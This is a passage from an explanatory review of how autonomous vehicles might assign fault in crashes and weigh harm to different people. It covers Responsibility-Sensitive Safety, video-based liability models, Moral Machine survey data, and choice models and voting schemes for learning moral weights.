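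When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must respond properly, which means braking at *b*_min or harder once the response time is over. The front car must not brake harder than *b*_max. Whoever fails to respond properly is responsible for a resulting crash. The proper response depends on how the two cars came to be too close, so the software has to record when the situation became dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, in their model, no collisions occur if every road user responds properly. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this with a computer-checked proof for cars following one another.

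The proof cannot show that the numbers in the formula are right. If *b*_max is 6 m/s² instead of 8, the minimum distance falls to 9.0 m, so a driver following at 10 m would be too close at 8 m/s² but not at 6. If the front car then braked at 7 m/s² and the two collided, using the lower value could shift responsibility from the rear driver to the front one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these parameters because they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

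For pedestrians, RSS combines distances with priority. If someone steps onto a crossing against a red light, the car must brake if it is far enough away to stop, but it is not responsible for hitting them if it is already too close. In another example, a pedestrian runs along a residential road at 10 km/h and hits a car that has entered their path. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold the pedestrian responsible if the car entered more than about 15 m ahead. However, the response time and braking rate they give imply a stopping distance of about 5 m, so it is unclear who would be responsible at 10 m.

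RSS includes a further assumption for people hidden from view, such as a child behind a parked car. The car must drive as though someone could be there, but it may assume that a hidden person will not emerge faster than a set speed. This assumed speed can vary by place, so a regulator could set it higher near a school, which would make cars slow down more. In a crash like the one in Santa Monica, the assumed speed could determine whether the car was responsible under RSS.

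Under RSS, sometimes nobody is responsible for a collision. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment around a stopped vehicle, and the car behind it, which kept a proper distance, hits the stopped vehicle. The driver behind was entitled to assume that the car ahead was also keeping a safe distance. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not part of the collision. A planner that records fault only for the people who might collide would therefore record no fault in this case.

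### Assigning fault after a crash

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *AITP*, trained a vision-language model to judge from video whether one road user was mainly responsible, two shared responsibility equally, or no accident happened. In tests on 5,254 videos, the best version agreed with the human label for 73% of accident videos and 76% of all videos. Four fairly small general-purpose models agreed with the human label for between 6% and 34% of accident videos, largely because they often failed to detect the accident. Giving the trained model the text of relevant traffic laws raised agreement by only about half a percentage point. The labels separate fault of more than 70% from a roughly equal split, so a 65–35 case has no clear category.

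Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficRAG*, instead estimate each party's percentage of the liability. Their system describes a crash video in words, retrieves relevant Chinese laws and similar past cases, and writes a report that divides the liability. They kept part of their 1,584-case dataset for testing. The system's estimates differed from the reference shares by 5.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31.8 for a version of the system without laws or past cases. Adding only past cases reduced the error to 15.7 points, while adding only laws reduced it to 23.6, which suggests that the percentages depend more on precedent than on the wording of the rules. Li and colleagues revised or excluded some ambiguous cases, so ordinary crashes may be harder to judge. They also say that a person must review every report.

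Video from the car itself shows what its driver could see. *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses such recordings to predict each party's share of responsibility, such as 60% for a pedestrian and 40% for the driver. *Interpretable Traffic Responsibility from Dashcam Video via Legal Multi Agent Reasoning* (2026) links dashcam videos to types of responsibility and to Chinese traffic law. All these systems analyse crashes that have already happened, whereas a planner would have to make the same judgement about a predicted crash.

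Simulators also assign fault, often by simple geometric rules. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, a car is at fault if it drives into a vehicle ahead, but not if it is stationary when another vehicle hits it. Any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist counts as the car's fault. RSS would clear the car in some of these collisions, such as when a pedestrian crosses against a red light and steps out too late for the car to avoid them.

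Even methods with the same definition of fault can produce different verdicts. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, generated simulated crashes and attributed each one to the automated car if a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. They tried three models of such a driver. The car was responsible in 88.7% of crashes under the first model, 79.7% under the second, and 97.1% under the third, which was based on RSS. It was responsible under all three models in 73.8% of crashes and under none in 2.2%, so the verdict in the remaining 24% depended on the choice of model. The high percentages are a poor guide to real traffic, because the researchers designed the scenarios to produce avoidable crashes.

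Judgements of fault also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. In one setting of *AETHER* (2026), a testbed for driving software, the other vehicles replayed recorded movements. Of the 200 vehicle collisions classed as not the tested car's fault in that setting, 98% were rear-end collisions. When the other vehicles could react, collisions classed as not the tested car's fault became much rarer, while those classed as its fault barely changed. Labels from replayed traffic would therefore exaggerate how often other people are to blame.

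### How much less should the pedestrian count?

Suppose the software has somehow established fault. In the example with the cyclists, staying in lane carries an expected harm of 0.20 for one pedestrian, and swerving carries 0.16 for two cyclists together. Now suppose the pedestrian crossed unlawfully and the cyclists did nothing wrong. Geisslinger and colleagues reduce the harm to a responsible person by multiplying it by (1 − *r*), where *r* is at least 0 and always less than 1. In their planner this discount affects only one part of a larger cost function, but its effect is easiest to see alone:

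| Discount *r* | Cost of staying in lane | Cost of swerving | Lower-cost option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | Swerve |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.16 | Swerve |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.16 | Stay in lane |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | Stay in lane |

The break-even value of *r* is 1 − 0.16/0.20, or 0.2. Halving every harm estimate would not change this value, although the same error reversed the decision when fault added a fixed 3 points. An error in the estimate for only one person would change it. For example, if the true chance of hitting the pedestrian were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the expected harm of staying in lane would be 0.24 and the break-even value would rise to one third.

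The outcome in this case depends on the size of the discount, which no measurement determines. Geisslinger and colleagues say the discount should depend on the kind and severity of the violation, but they leave the amount to future research. They did not evaluate this part of the planner in their 2,000 scenarios because the simulated road users did not interact with the car.

A designer might set *r* equal to the pedestrian's share of legal liability. Errors in estimating that share could then change what the car does. If the true share were 18%, the car should swerve, but an estimate 5.5 points too high would keep it in its lane. The idea is also doubtful in principle, because someone who should bear 18% of the cost of a crash does not obviously have an 18% weaker claim to be kept safe.

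### Whether fault should count at all

The main argument for a discount is fairness, because the cyclists followed the rules and swerving would expose them to a danger that somebody else created. A stronger version is that people who break the law give up some of their right to protection. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) mention this idea in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* as a possible reason people might prefer to spare lawful pedestrians.

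But a car can protect the cyclists without discounting harm to the pedestrian. RSS allows a car to take evasive action only if it still responds properly to everyone else. A swerve with a 0.2 chance of hitting each cyclist would probably fail that condition, so the car would brake in its lane whether or not the pedestrian had crossed lawfully. People who think the pedestrian's conduct should matter therefore need a reason other than concern for the cyclists.

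Deterrence might be a reason to give less weight to the safety of people who are at fault. Geisslinger and colleagues worry that pedestrians will step out in front of autonomous vehicles, knowing that they will stop, and suggest that counting responsibility could discourage this. The effect is likely to be weak. A modest discount for fault should not stop a car from braking when it can do so without endangering anyone else, so pedestrians could still step out and rely on it to stop. The discount matters mostly in the rare cases where protecting the pedestrian would endanger someone else, and pedestrians would hardly think about those before stepping off the kerb. A discount large enough to frighten people would also be harder to justify.

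One objection is that the penalty is out of proportion. Crossing against a light usually earns a small fine at most, while a discount can expose a person to serious injury. At *r* = 0.9, the car would accept almost ten times as much expected harm to the pedestrian as to someone who had obeyed the rules. A defender can reply that the discount is not a punishment, since somebody has to bear the risk, and that the car always gives the pedestrian some weight if *r* is below 1. That reply works best for unavoidable crashes, but Geisslinger and colleagues intend their principles for all driving situations. A car might therefore also leave less room when passing someone who is crossing unlawfully, even when it could easily have slowed down.

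Children raise a different problem because they may not understand the rule they are breaking, and Agrawal and colleagues found evidence that people make allowances for this. The software could set *r* to zero for anyone who looks like a child. Koschi and colleagues already suggest dropping the assumption of lawful behaviour for a child playing beside the road. However, Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately exclude age from their harm estimates. A designer who agrees with them would have to either explain why age may affect fault but not harm, or apply the same discount to a six-year-old as to an adult.

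Finally, someone may have misread the signal. A pedestrian who misread it broke the rule but may deserve little blame, and if the car misread it, the pedestrian may have done nothing wrong. The software can allow for its own uncertainty by multiplying *r* by the probability that a violation occurred. With *r* = 0.25, the car in the example would stay in its lane only if it were more than 80% sure that the pedestrian had crossed unlawfully. This helps only if the probability is well calibrated, and it does not account for a pedestrian's honest mistake, which a camera cannot distinguish from recklessness.

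## Collecting human judgements about crashes

Under the 2017 proposal, human labels would determine how much a pedestrian's fault should count against the harm they would suffer, because sensors and crash databases cannot settle this. Researchers have collected judgements about driverless cars with an online game, questionnaires and a driving simulation. The answers differ, partly because the studies asked different questions.

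### The Moral Machine

The largest collection comes from the Moral Machine website, which opened in June 2016. Each dilemma shows a driverless car whose brakes have suddenly failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The user clicks on the outcome they prefer. This is a pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two outcomes is better. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

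Each group has one to five characters, drawn from 20 types. These include a baby in a pushchair, boys and girls, adults, elderly people, doctors, executives, athletes, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session has 13 dilemmas. Two focus on each of six attributes (species, number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status), and the thirteenth is entirely random. The software also varies which group the car will hit if it does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing on a green light, on a red light or without a signal. Together, these variations give about 26 million possible dilemmas.

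The generator mostly varies one of the six attributes at a time. In an age dilemma, every younger character has an older counterpart of the same sex in the other group, so the groups are equal in size. In a number dilemma, the larger group contains the same characters as the smaller one plus some extra ones. A choice between one child and three elderly people can therefore appear only in the random dilemma. With so many users, there are still roughly three million random dilemmas.

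For each attribute, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often users spared a group with it than a group with its opposite, averaging over everything else that varied. The difference for young over elderly characters was 0.49. Since exactly one group survives, users spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older one about 25%. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more characters over fewer were stronger. Users had a moderate preference for people crossing lawfully, and weaker ones for fit people, for women, and for pedestrians over passengers. The weakest preference, at 0.06, was for staying on course, which users chose about 53% of the time. Compared with a lone adult, users were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a lone girl and 16 points less likely to spare a lone cat.

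A planner could not use these figures directly as weights, because they depend on the mix of dilemmas as well as on what people value. The site later added a few dilemmas between similar groups, such as men against men, which Awad and colleagues left out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal representation would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, and increase the effects of lawfulness, staying on course and being a passenger.

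### Who answered, and where

Press coverage and social media brought people to the site. According to *Inside the Moral Machine*, it was especially popular on Japanese Twitter and on the Russian-language network VK. About 70% of respondents were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reweighted the US respondents who had filled in a demographic survey to match the US population by age, sex, income and education. The results changed little, except for the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. But reweighting is reliable only if people who chose to use the site make similar judgements to people of the same age, sex, income and education who did not.

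Differences between countries were larger than differences between demographic groups. Neither age, gender, education, income, politics nor religion reversed any of the nine average preferences. To compare countries, the researchers took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar preferences, which produced three clusters:

| Cluster | Countries | Distinctive preferences |
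|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Stronger than the Southern cluster for humans over pets |
| Eastern | Many East Asian and Islamic countries, such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia | Much weaker for the young and for people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger for the young, women, fit people and those of higher status; weaker for humans over pets |

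All three clusters favoured lawful pedestrians to a similar extent, but individual countries varied. Respondents in poorer countries and countries with weaker rule of law were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because these respondents are more used to seeing people break rules. A discount for fault learned from one country's answers might therefore seem too harsh or too lenient in another.

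Combining answers from different countries also requires a value judgement. Counting every answer equally gives the most weight to the countries where the site was popular. Weighting countries equally gives Luxembourg as much influence as China, while weighting them by population gives a few large countries most of the influence. Awad and colleagues consider each option defensible but open to criticism, and use the answers without reweighting them.

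### Approving of a car and buying one

Before the Moral Machine opened, three of its creators, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, asked Americans about cars that sacrifice their own passengers. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016) reports their six online surveys of 1,928 people in total, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each. The ratings in the table are out of 100.

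| Survey | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Median likelihood of buying, for someone imagining a relative in the car: 50 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises casualties |
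| 4 | 267 | Median points for a car that sacrifices its passenger to save ten: 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for one's own purchase |
| 5 | 376 | Average support for legally requiring the sacrifice was below 50 in every version |
| 6 | 393 | Median likelihood of buying: 59 if the government does not require such sacrifices, 21 if it does |

Bonnefon and colleagues describe a social dilemma in which people would like everyone else to have a car that minimises casualties, but each person has a reason to buy one that protects its occupants. A law requiring cars to minimise casualties could solve the problem, but most respondents disliked the idea and said they would be less likely to buy such a car. If automated cars are safer overall, the law could cause more deaths by slowing adoption than it prevents in crashes that force a choice between lives. This last step is speculative,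 because a stated intention to buy a product not yet on sale is weak evidence about later purchases, and because robotaxi passengers do not choose a crash policy by buying a car.

The same person can give different labels for the same crash, depending on the question. When asked what is moral, most respondents would sacrifice the passenger to save ten people, but they are much less favourable to this when asked what they would buy or what the law should require. Collecting more responses would not remove this difference, so researchers have to decide which question to ask. The Moral Machine's question, "What should the self-driving car do?", does not specify whether "should" refers to morality, the law or the kind of car the user would like to own.

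### Choosing a lane in virtual reality

Questionnaires let people think for as long as they like about a crash they never see. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) instead put participants in the driver's seat of a virtual car. They recruited 216 unpaid volunteers in and around Osnabrück, Germany, and analysed the choices of 189, whose average age was 24. Each wore a headset and used the arrow keys to choose between two lanes. The car travelled at a constant 36 km/h through fog, which gave the driver four seconds to decide. The software disabled the controls when the car was 15 m from the figures ahead, because after that point it could not have finished changing lanes.

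Almost all drivers hit the smaller group. Only 7 of the 189 drivers hit the larger group when the choice was between one adult and two, or between one and six, and 12 did when it was between one and four. Drivers also tended to spare younger people. Because children are also smaller, the researchers repeated the comparison with a kneeling adult as tall as the child, and drivers still favoured the child.

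Other scenes resembled the altered Santa Monica case, with a child in the road and an adult on the pavement. Most drivers steered onto the pavement and hit the adult. Most also hit one pedestrian on the pavement to spare two or more adults in the road. Faulhaber and colleagues had expected people to protect pedestrians on the pavement, who have not accepted the risks of stepping into traffic, but being on the pavement made little difference. The scenes did not show why anyone was standing in the road, so we cannot tell from them how much fault would have mattered.

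In the last set of scenes, one lane led off a cliff and the other towards a group of two to seven adults. About half the drivers were willing to go over the cliff to spare even the smallest groups. The model that best fitted the overall results was one in which drivers became consistently willing to do so once there were five people in the road. This willingness contrasts with the survey respondents' reluctance to buy a self-sacrificing car, but the drivers in the experiment were in no real danger, and some of the younger volunteers may have treated it as a game.

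The experiment also lost fifteen volunteers, who did not finish because of nausea or because they objected to the set-up, and some were uncomfortable with hitting virtual people. Refusing to choose a victim expresses a moral view that might have mattered, but the results do not include it.

### Death with certainty

The surveys left out uncertainty about outcomes. In the Moral Machine, everyone in the chosen group dies. Awad and colleagues call this assumption of certainty technologically unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the project manageable. It also leaves out the collision probabilities and degrees of injury that a planner calculates.

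In the earlier example with the cyclists, staying in lane carried an expected harm of 0.20 for one pedestrian, and swerving carried 0.08 for each of two cyclists. A third cyclist with the same risk would raise the total for swerving to 0.24. A person who wants the lowest total would then stay in lane, but a person who first wants to keep anyone from facing a very high risk, and considers the number of people only to break ties, would still swerve. In the Moral Machine, everybody in danger faces the same certain death, so both would save five people rather than one, and we could not tell them apart even from 40 million answers.

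Participants may also make their own assumptions about how likely each outcome is. Some of the virtual drivers said afterwards that 36 km/h was too slow to kill anyone. One had avoided the cliff by driving into the group, expecting to injure people but not kill them. Without his explanation, the researchers would have interpreted this choice as a preference for his own life over several others, when he thought he was choosing injuries over a death.

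The same problem affects the finding about age. Drivers may spare children because children have more years left to live, or because they expect a child to be more badly hurt, and their choices alone do not show which. Faulhaber and colleagues suggest that people may be minimising lost years of healthy life instead of counting deaths. If so, a system that learned a separate weight for age might count the same consideration twice when its harm estimate also included a child's vulnerability.

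### When people may ask for equal treatment

The Moral Machine doesn't let users say that a car should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this matters with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, asking about one attribute at a time. Randomly selected participants had to choose which group a car should kill, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally. On gender, 87.7% of those who had to choose would save women over men, while 97.9% of those with the third option chose equal treatment.

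These results are compatible. Someone who sees no moral difference between two people still has to click on one of them, and a slight leaning is enough to decide which. If most people lean the same way, the combined responses look like a strong preference. A learning algorithm would then give gender a substantial weight, which nearly everyone would reject if asked about it directly.

In a published reply, Awad and colleagues object that the first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The third option could just as accurately have said that the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had tested a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question, with 843 Americans. Support for ignoring gender (92.6%), fitness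 (88.8%) and status (84.7%) remained high. But on half the questions, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, and 53.1% now wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law.

The Moral Machine's creators also had unpublished data. After 13 dilemmas, users could adjust nine sliders to show how much each attribute should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and the lawful remained strong. The most common setting was the midpoint for gender, fitness, staying on course, being a passenger and social status, although the same users' choices in the dilemmas had favoured people of higher status. Awad and colleagues interpret this preference as an implicit bias that users would not want a car to act on.

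The slider answers may also be biased, because each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices. The results look similar when only the sliders that users moved are counted, but a user can move a slider and still stop close to where it began. Users had also just chosen between lives in 13 dilemmas, which may have influenced their answers.

Even so, results from both methods indicate that most people do not want a car to consider gender, fitness or status, and that they do want it to save more lives. The results differ on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment of children and elderly people when the option was available, while the slider users still clearly favoured the young. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only the situation, such as the number of people at risk, to one that also considers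 personal features. This does not settle the question of age, because the second car considered age, gender and status together, so participants could not choose a car that considered age but not status.

### Whether people repeat their answers

A person may answer the same question, worded the same way, differently on different days. The Moral Machine can hardly measure this because it has 26 million possible dilemmas, so a user almost never sees the same one twice. Awad and colleagues found that average preferences were much the same whether a dilemma came first or thirteenth in a session, but averages can stay stable while individuals change their minds, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

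To test whether individuals' moral judgements are stable, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks for *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*. Each question was about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer over it. Judgements about crashes may be more or less stable.

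The virtual drivers looked more consistent. In the cliff scenes, 5.2% of choices would have to change for every driver to follow a simple rule of the form "sacrifice myself if at least this many people are in the road". In the scenes with adults in the road and one on the pavement, the figure was 2.6%. However, these figures measure consistency within a single sitting of 15 to 20 minutes, in which each driver faced a series of similar scenes. A driver could follow a strict rule in that sitting and a different one the following week.

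If people change their minds at random, collecting more answers will average out the changes. But if they waver because two considerations seem almost equally strong, a single click records a confident preference that they do not have. Asking how sure they are, or asking again later, would reveal this uncertainty, which a single session of forced choices does not capture.

### Agreement is not correctness

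Even if researchers solved all these problems and knew exactly what people think, a car that matched people's answers might still act wrongly. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that researchers who score a system by its agreement with survey answers treat a measure of popularity as a measure of ethics. He objects to using dilemmas as benchmarks, which are datasets paired with a way of scoring performance on them. A dataset for recognising apples in photographs can contain correct answers, but one for moral dilemmas contains what people said, so a perfect score shows only that the system agrees with them.

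LaCroix also thinks that this misuses the trolley problem, whose variants are meant to show what makes people's intuitions change. The conclusion drawn from them is conditional: if you have these intuitions, this principle may explain them. He thinks a moral dilemma has no right answer by design, so it cannot be used to mark decisions as right or wrong. He also worries that a manufacturer could use a high score to advertise a car as ethical.

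This second argument goes too far. Some of the philosophers' cases do seem to have right answers. Foot took it as obvious that her tram driver should steer towards one workman instead of five, and the puzzle only works if the reader agrees. A driverless car that killed five people to save a cat would be making a mistake, and a test that caught this would be useful. But the first argument does not depend on the second, because even if every dilemma had a right answer, a majority could get it wrong.

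LaCroix grants that if there are no objective moral facts, public opinion is the closest thing to a standard, but he considers this beside the point. He objects that researchers often present a sociological finding as a moral one, and that over time the field forgets the difference. A researcher who openly claimed to measure social acceptability would avoid this criticism. The Moral Machine paper partly does so, since Awad and colleagues say that policymakers need to know public preferences but need not follow them. However, some of the same researchers also helped propose a system that would make such decisions by aggregating people's votes, which treats the answers as more than information for policymakers.

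A better reply allows for moral facts. A car needs a policy for crashes before one happens, philosophers disagree about which policy is right, and the public has to live with whichever is chosen. Society's considered judgement may then be the best stand-in for a correct answer, much as a jury's verdict stands in for the truth about a crime. We can rely on juries without believing that a verdict makes someone guilty, and we allow appeals because verdicts can be wrong.

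That defence depends on the judgements being "considered". Jurors hear evidence and arguments and discuss them before they decide, while a Moral Machine user looks at a picture and clicks. Users' slider settings for social status contradicted their clicks, so for at least one attribute the clicks do not represent what they think on reflection. The defence therefore supports asking people after they have seen the probabilities, heard the objections and had a chance to revise their answers, much more strongly than it supports training a car on the existing clicks.

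## Learning weights from many people's judgements

The Moral Machine recorded which outcome each user chose, but a vehicle's planner needs a weight for each feature, meaning how much that feature counts in a decision. Researchers estimate a person's weights by assuming a formula that links them to the person's choices, then finding the weights that best explain those choices. People's weights differ, so someone must also decide how to combine them.

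### From weights to choices

A choice model begins with utility, a score for how good an option is in one person's eyes. In the simplest version, utility is a weighted sum of features. It works like the wrongness formula in the 2017 proposal, except that higher is better, so features that count against an option have negative weights. Take the earlier case in which staying in lane carries an expected harm of 0.20 for a pedestrian who crossed unlawfully, while swerving carries 0.16 for two cyclists who did nothing wrong. Suppose Anna's utility is

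utility = −10 × (expected harm) − 0.5 × (1 if the people endangered were not at fault, otherwise 0)

Staying in lane then scores −2.0 and swerving −2.1, so Anna prefers staying by 0.1.

People do not always choose the option they value more, especially when the difference is small. The model allows for this by adding random noise to both utilities and assuming that the person picks whichever option comes out higher. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the noise on each option is normal with a variance of ½, so the noise in the difference has a variance of 1. The probability of choosing option x over option z is then

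P(x over z) = Φ(U(x) − U(z))

where U is utility and Φ(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve instead, 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

| Utility difference d | Probability, normal curve | Probability, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 52% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 95% |

The two curves have almost the same shape once the weights are rescaled, so the choice between them rarely matters.

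To learn a person's weights, the algorithm uses the formula in reverse and finds the weights that make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. This method is called maximum likelihood. If Anna stays in lane in three out of four such dilemmas, the best estimate of her utility difference in the normal model is 0.67, because that value gives a 75% probability of staying in lane. A computer can find the best weights efficiently because the likelihood has no local maxima lower than the highest point, where the search could get stuck.

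If Anna stays in lane four times out of four, however, the best estimate of the difference is infinite, because every increase in it makes her answers more probable. The same problem affects Moral Machine data, which has more than 20 features and only about 14 choices per user. Some set of weights will usually predict all 14 choices correctly, and multiplying those weights by ten will make the choices even more probable. Something other than the user's own choices has to limit the size of the weights.

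### Borrowing information from other people

One remedy is to use other people's choices. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) first reduce the number of weights by translating the Moral Machine's characters and crossing signals into 18 more abstract features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor". A choice involving an elderly woman then also provides information about how the user values elderly men. Utility is a weighted sum of these features, and a logistic curve turns utility differences into choice probabilities.

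They then assume that each person's weights come from a distribution shared by a group, such as a country:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ_group)

Here wᵢ is the list of weights for person i, and w_group is the group's average. The matrix Σ_group describes how much members differ on each weight and which weights tend to vary together. Kim and colleagues expect, for example, that a culture that values infants highly will also value pregnant women highly, so evidence about one weight helps to estimate the other. A model with individual and group levels like this is called hierarchical. The algorithm estimates the individual weights, the group average and the matrix together, which Kim and colleagues illustrate with 99 Danish users who made 13 choices each.

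Suppose that, for a single weight, the group average is 2 and the variance between people is 1. One woman's eight choices, taken alone, suggest a weight of 5, with an error variance of 4. The model combines the two figures in proportion to their reliability and estimates her weight at 2.6. If she answered ten times as many questions and the error variance fell to 0.4, the estimate would rise to 4.1. The more questions a person answers, the less the group average affects the estimate.

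To test the model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 choices from each of 10,000 randomly selected users. They fitted the model to eight of each user's choices and predicted the other five. They also varied how many users the model could learn from at once, from 4 to 128, and compared it with three simpler models. Two gave everyone the same weights, one for the original characters and the other for the abstract features. The third gave each user weights unconnected to anyone else's.

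The separate models did not become more accurate as the number of users grew, because one user's choices did not affect another's weights. The hierarchical model improved steadily and did better than both the separate models and the shared weights. People therefore differ enough for individual weights to help, though they are similar enough that one person's answers help predict another's. The model's predictions were least certain for the dilemmas that took users longest to answer.

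Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give figures for separate models on several datasets, testing them on choices that the models had not seen:

| Decision | Features | Comparisons per person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 5 | 480 | 87.8% |
| Who receives donated food | 7 | 45 | 79.5% |
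| Moral Machine | 20 | 69 | 60.1% |

For the Moral Machine, 60.1% is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The predicted probabilities were worse than chance, with a log loss (a penalty for confident mistakes) of 1.005, while answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.693. More data per person would probably help, but the food models did much better with fewer comparisons. The Moral Machine models had more weights to learn. They also described each group only by counting its characters, so they could not account for whether pedestrians were crossing lawfully, which mattered to many users. Some of the unpredictability may also come from the users, as in the kidney study, where participants contradicted themselves on 6.9% of repeated questions.

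Using the group's data to estimate each person's weights reduces such errors but can make the estimates less accurate for people with unusual views. The woman whose choices suggested a weight of 5 received an estimate of 2.6. She may have answered carelessly, or she may belong to a minority that holds a different view. A normal distribution has one peak, so it represents a group split between two opposing views as one widely spread around the middle.

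### A vote among 1.3 million models

Kim and colleagues leave open how to turn many people's weights into one decision. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) propose letting models of people vote, an idea Conitzer and colleagues had raised earlier that year. Noothigattu and colleagues would use the system only when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

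Researchers first collect pairwise comparisons from many people, whom they call voters. They then fit a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each voter's comparisons to get that voter's weights, and average the weights for each feature across voters. When the car faces a dilemma, it uses the average weights to calculate the utility of each available option and picks the option with the highest utility. Researchers do the averaging in advance because a car cannot evaluate a million models in the last second before a crash.

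Noothigattu and colleagues learned weights from 18,254,285 comparisons made by 1,303,778 Moral Machine users. Each outcome had 23 features: the number of each of the 20 character types, the total number of characters, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing lawfully.

A theorem connects the calculation in the last step to voting, even though nobody ranks the options or counts ballots. Different voting rules often produce different winners from the same ballots. Suppose 40% of voters rank three options A, B, C, 35% rank them C, B, A, and 25% rank them B, C, A. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, elects A. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects B. A designer would normally have to justify choosing one rule over the others.

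Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if the voters' rankings all come from one Thurstone–Mosteller model, or from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. The option with the highest average utility then wins or ties for first place under every voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option do worse because voters ranked it higher. Plurality, Borda and most other familiar rules meet these conditions.

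The proof pairs each ranking that places A above B with the same ranking after only A and B are swapped. If A has the higher average utility, the original ranking is at least as common as the swapped one. Because this holds for every such pair, A is at least as well placed as B in every respect that a fair rule could consider, so no fair rule can elect B without also electing A.

The assumption about voters is much stronger than the conditions on the rule. If all rankings come from one model, all voters have the same underlying utilities and disagree only because of random noise. The theorem therefore applies to the imaginary population that the researchers create by averaging the 1.3 million separate models, not to those models themselves, whose weights differ. All reasonable rules give the same result for that population because the averaging has already removed the real disagreements.

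The model also assumes that the noise on different options is independent. This is doubtful when a planner compares hundreds of trajectories, because a voter who misjudges one will probably misjudge another that differs from it by ten centimetres.

Choosing the trajectory with the highest average utility has a practical advantage over counting real rankings, because with fixed weights a trajectory's score doesn't depend on which others the planner considered. Counting rankings can let losing trajectories change the result. Suppose half the voters rank five trajectories x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. The Borda count picks x, but it would pick y if the planner had never generated u and v, which nobody ranked first.

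The Moral Machine showed voters only deaths that were certain to happen, so the learned weights apply only to such deaths. Since utility is a weighted sum, an engineer could put in expected numbers of deaths instead. That would assume that voters consider a 10% risk of death for each of ten people exactly as bad as one certain death, but nobody asked them whether they do.

### What 98% agreement measures

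Noothigattu and colleagues tested the system on 3,000 dilemmas for each number of options. It agreed with their benchmark in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options, falling gradually to 95.1% with ten. They built the benchmark by repeatedly picking one of the 1.3 million voter models at random, generating a ranking from it, and then combining the rankings with the Borda count. The benchmark contained no votes by real people on these dilemmas. Because the system and the benchmark used the same learned weights, the percentages measure only how much is lost by averaging the weights in advance instead of using the individual models each time, and they could be just as high if every voter's model were badly wrong.

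The researchers say that they could not test the learning step in the same way, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million voters would collectively choose. They did test it on invented voters with known weights. Here they compared the winner according to the learned weights with the winner according to the true ones, in dilemmas with five options:

| Comparisons per voter | Same winner, 10 features | Same winner, 20 features |
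|---|---|---|
| 30 | 84.3% | 74.6% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 88.2% |

The Moral Machine data has 23 features and about 14 comparisons per voter, which makes it a harder case than any in the table. But the invented test used only 20 voters, and errors are more likely to cancel out among 1.3 million. Noothigattu and colleagues expect this to remove much of the noise, and they cite Kim and colleagues' method as a remedy for the shortage of comparisons. Errors that voters share, such as the exaggerated preference on gender, would remain.

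### When the average overrules the majority

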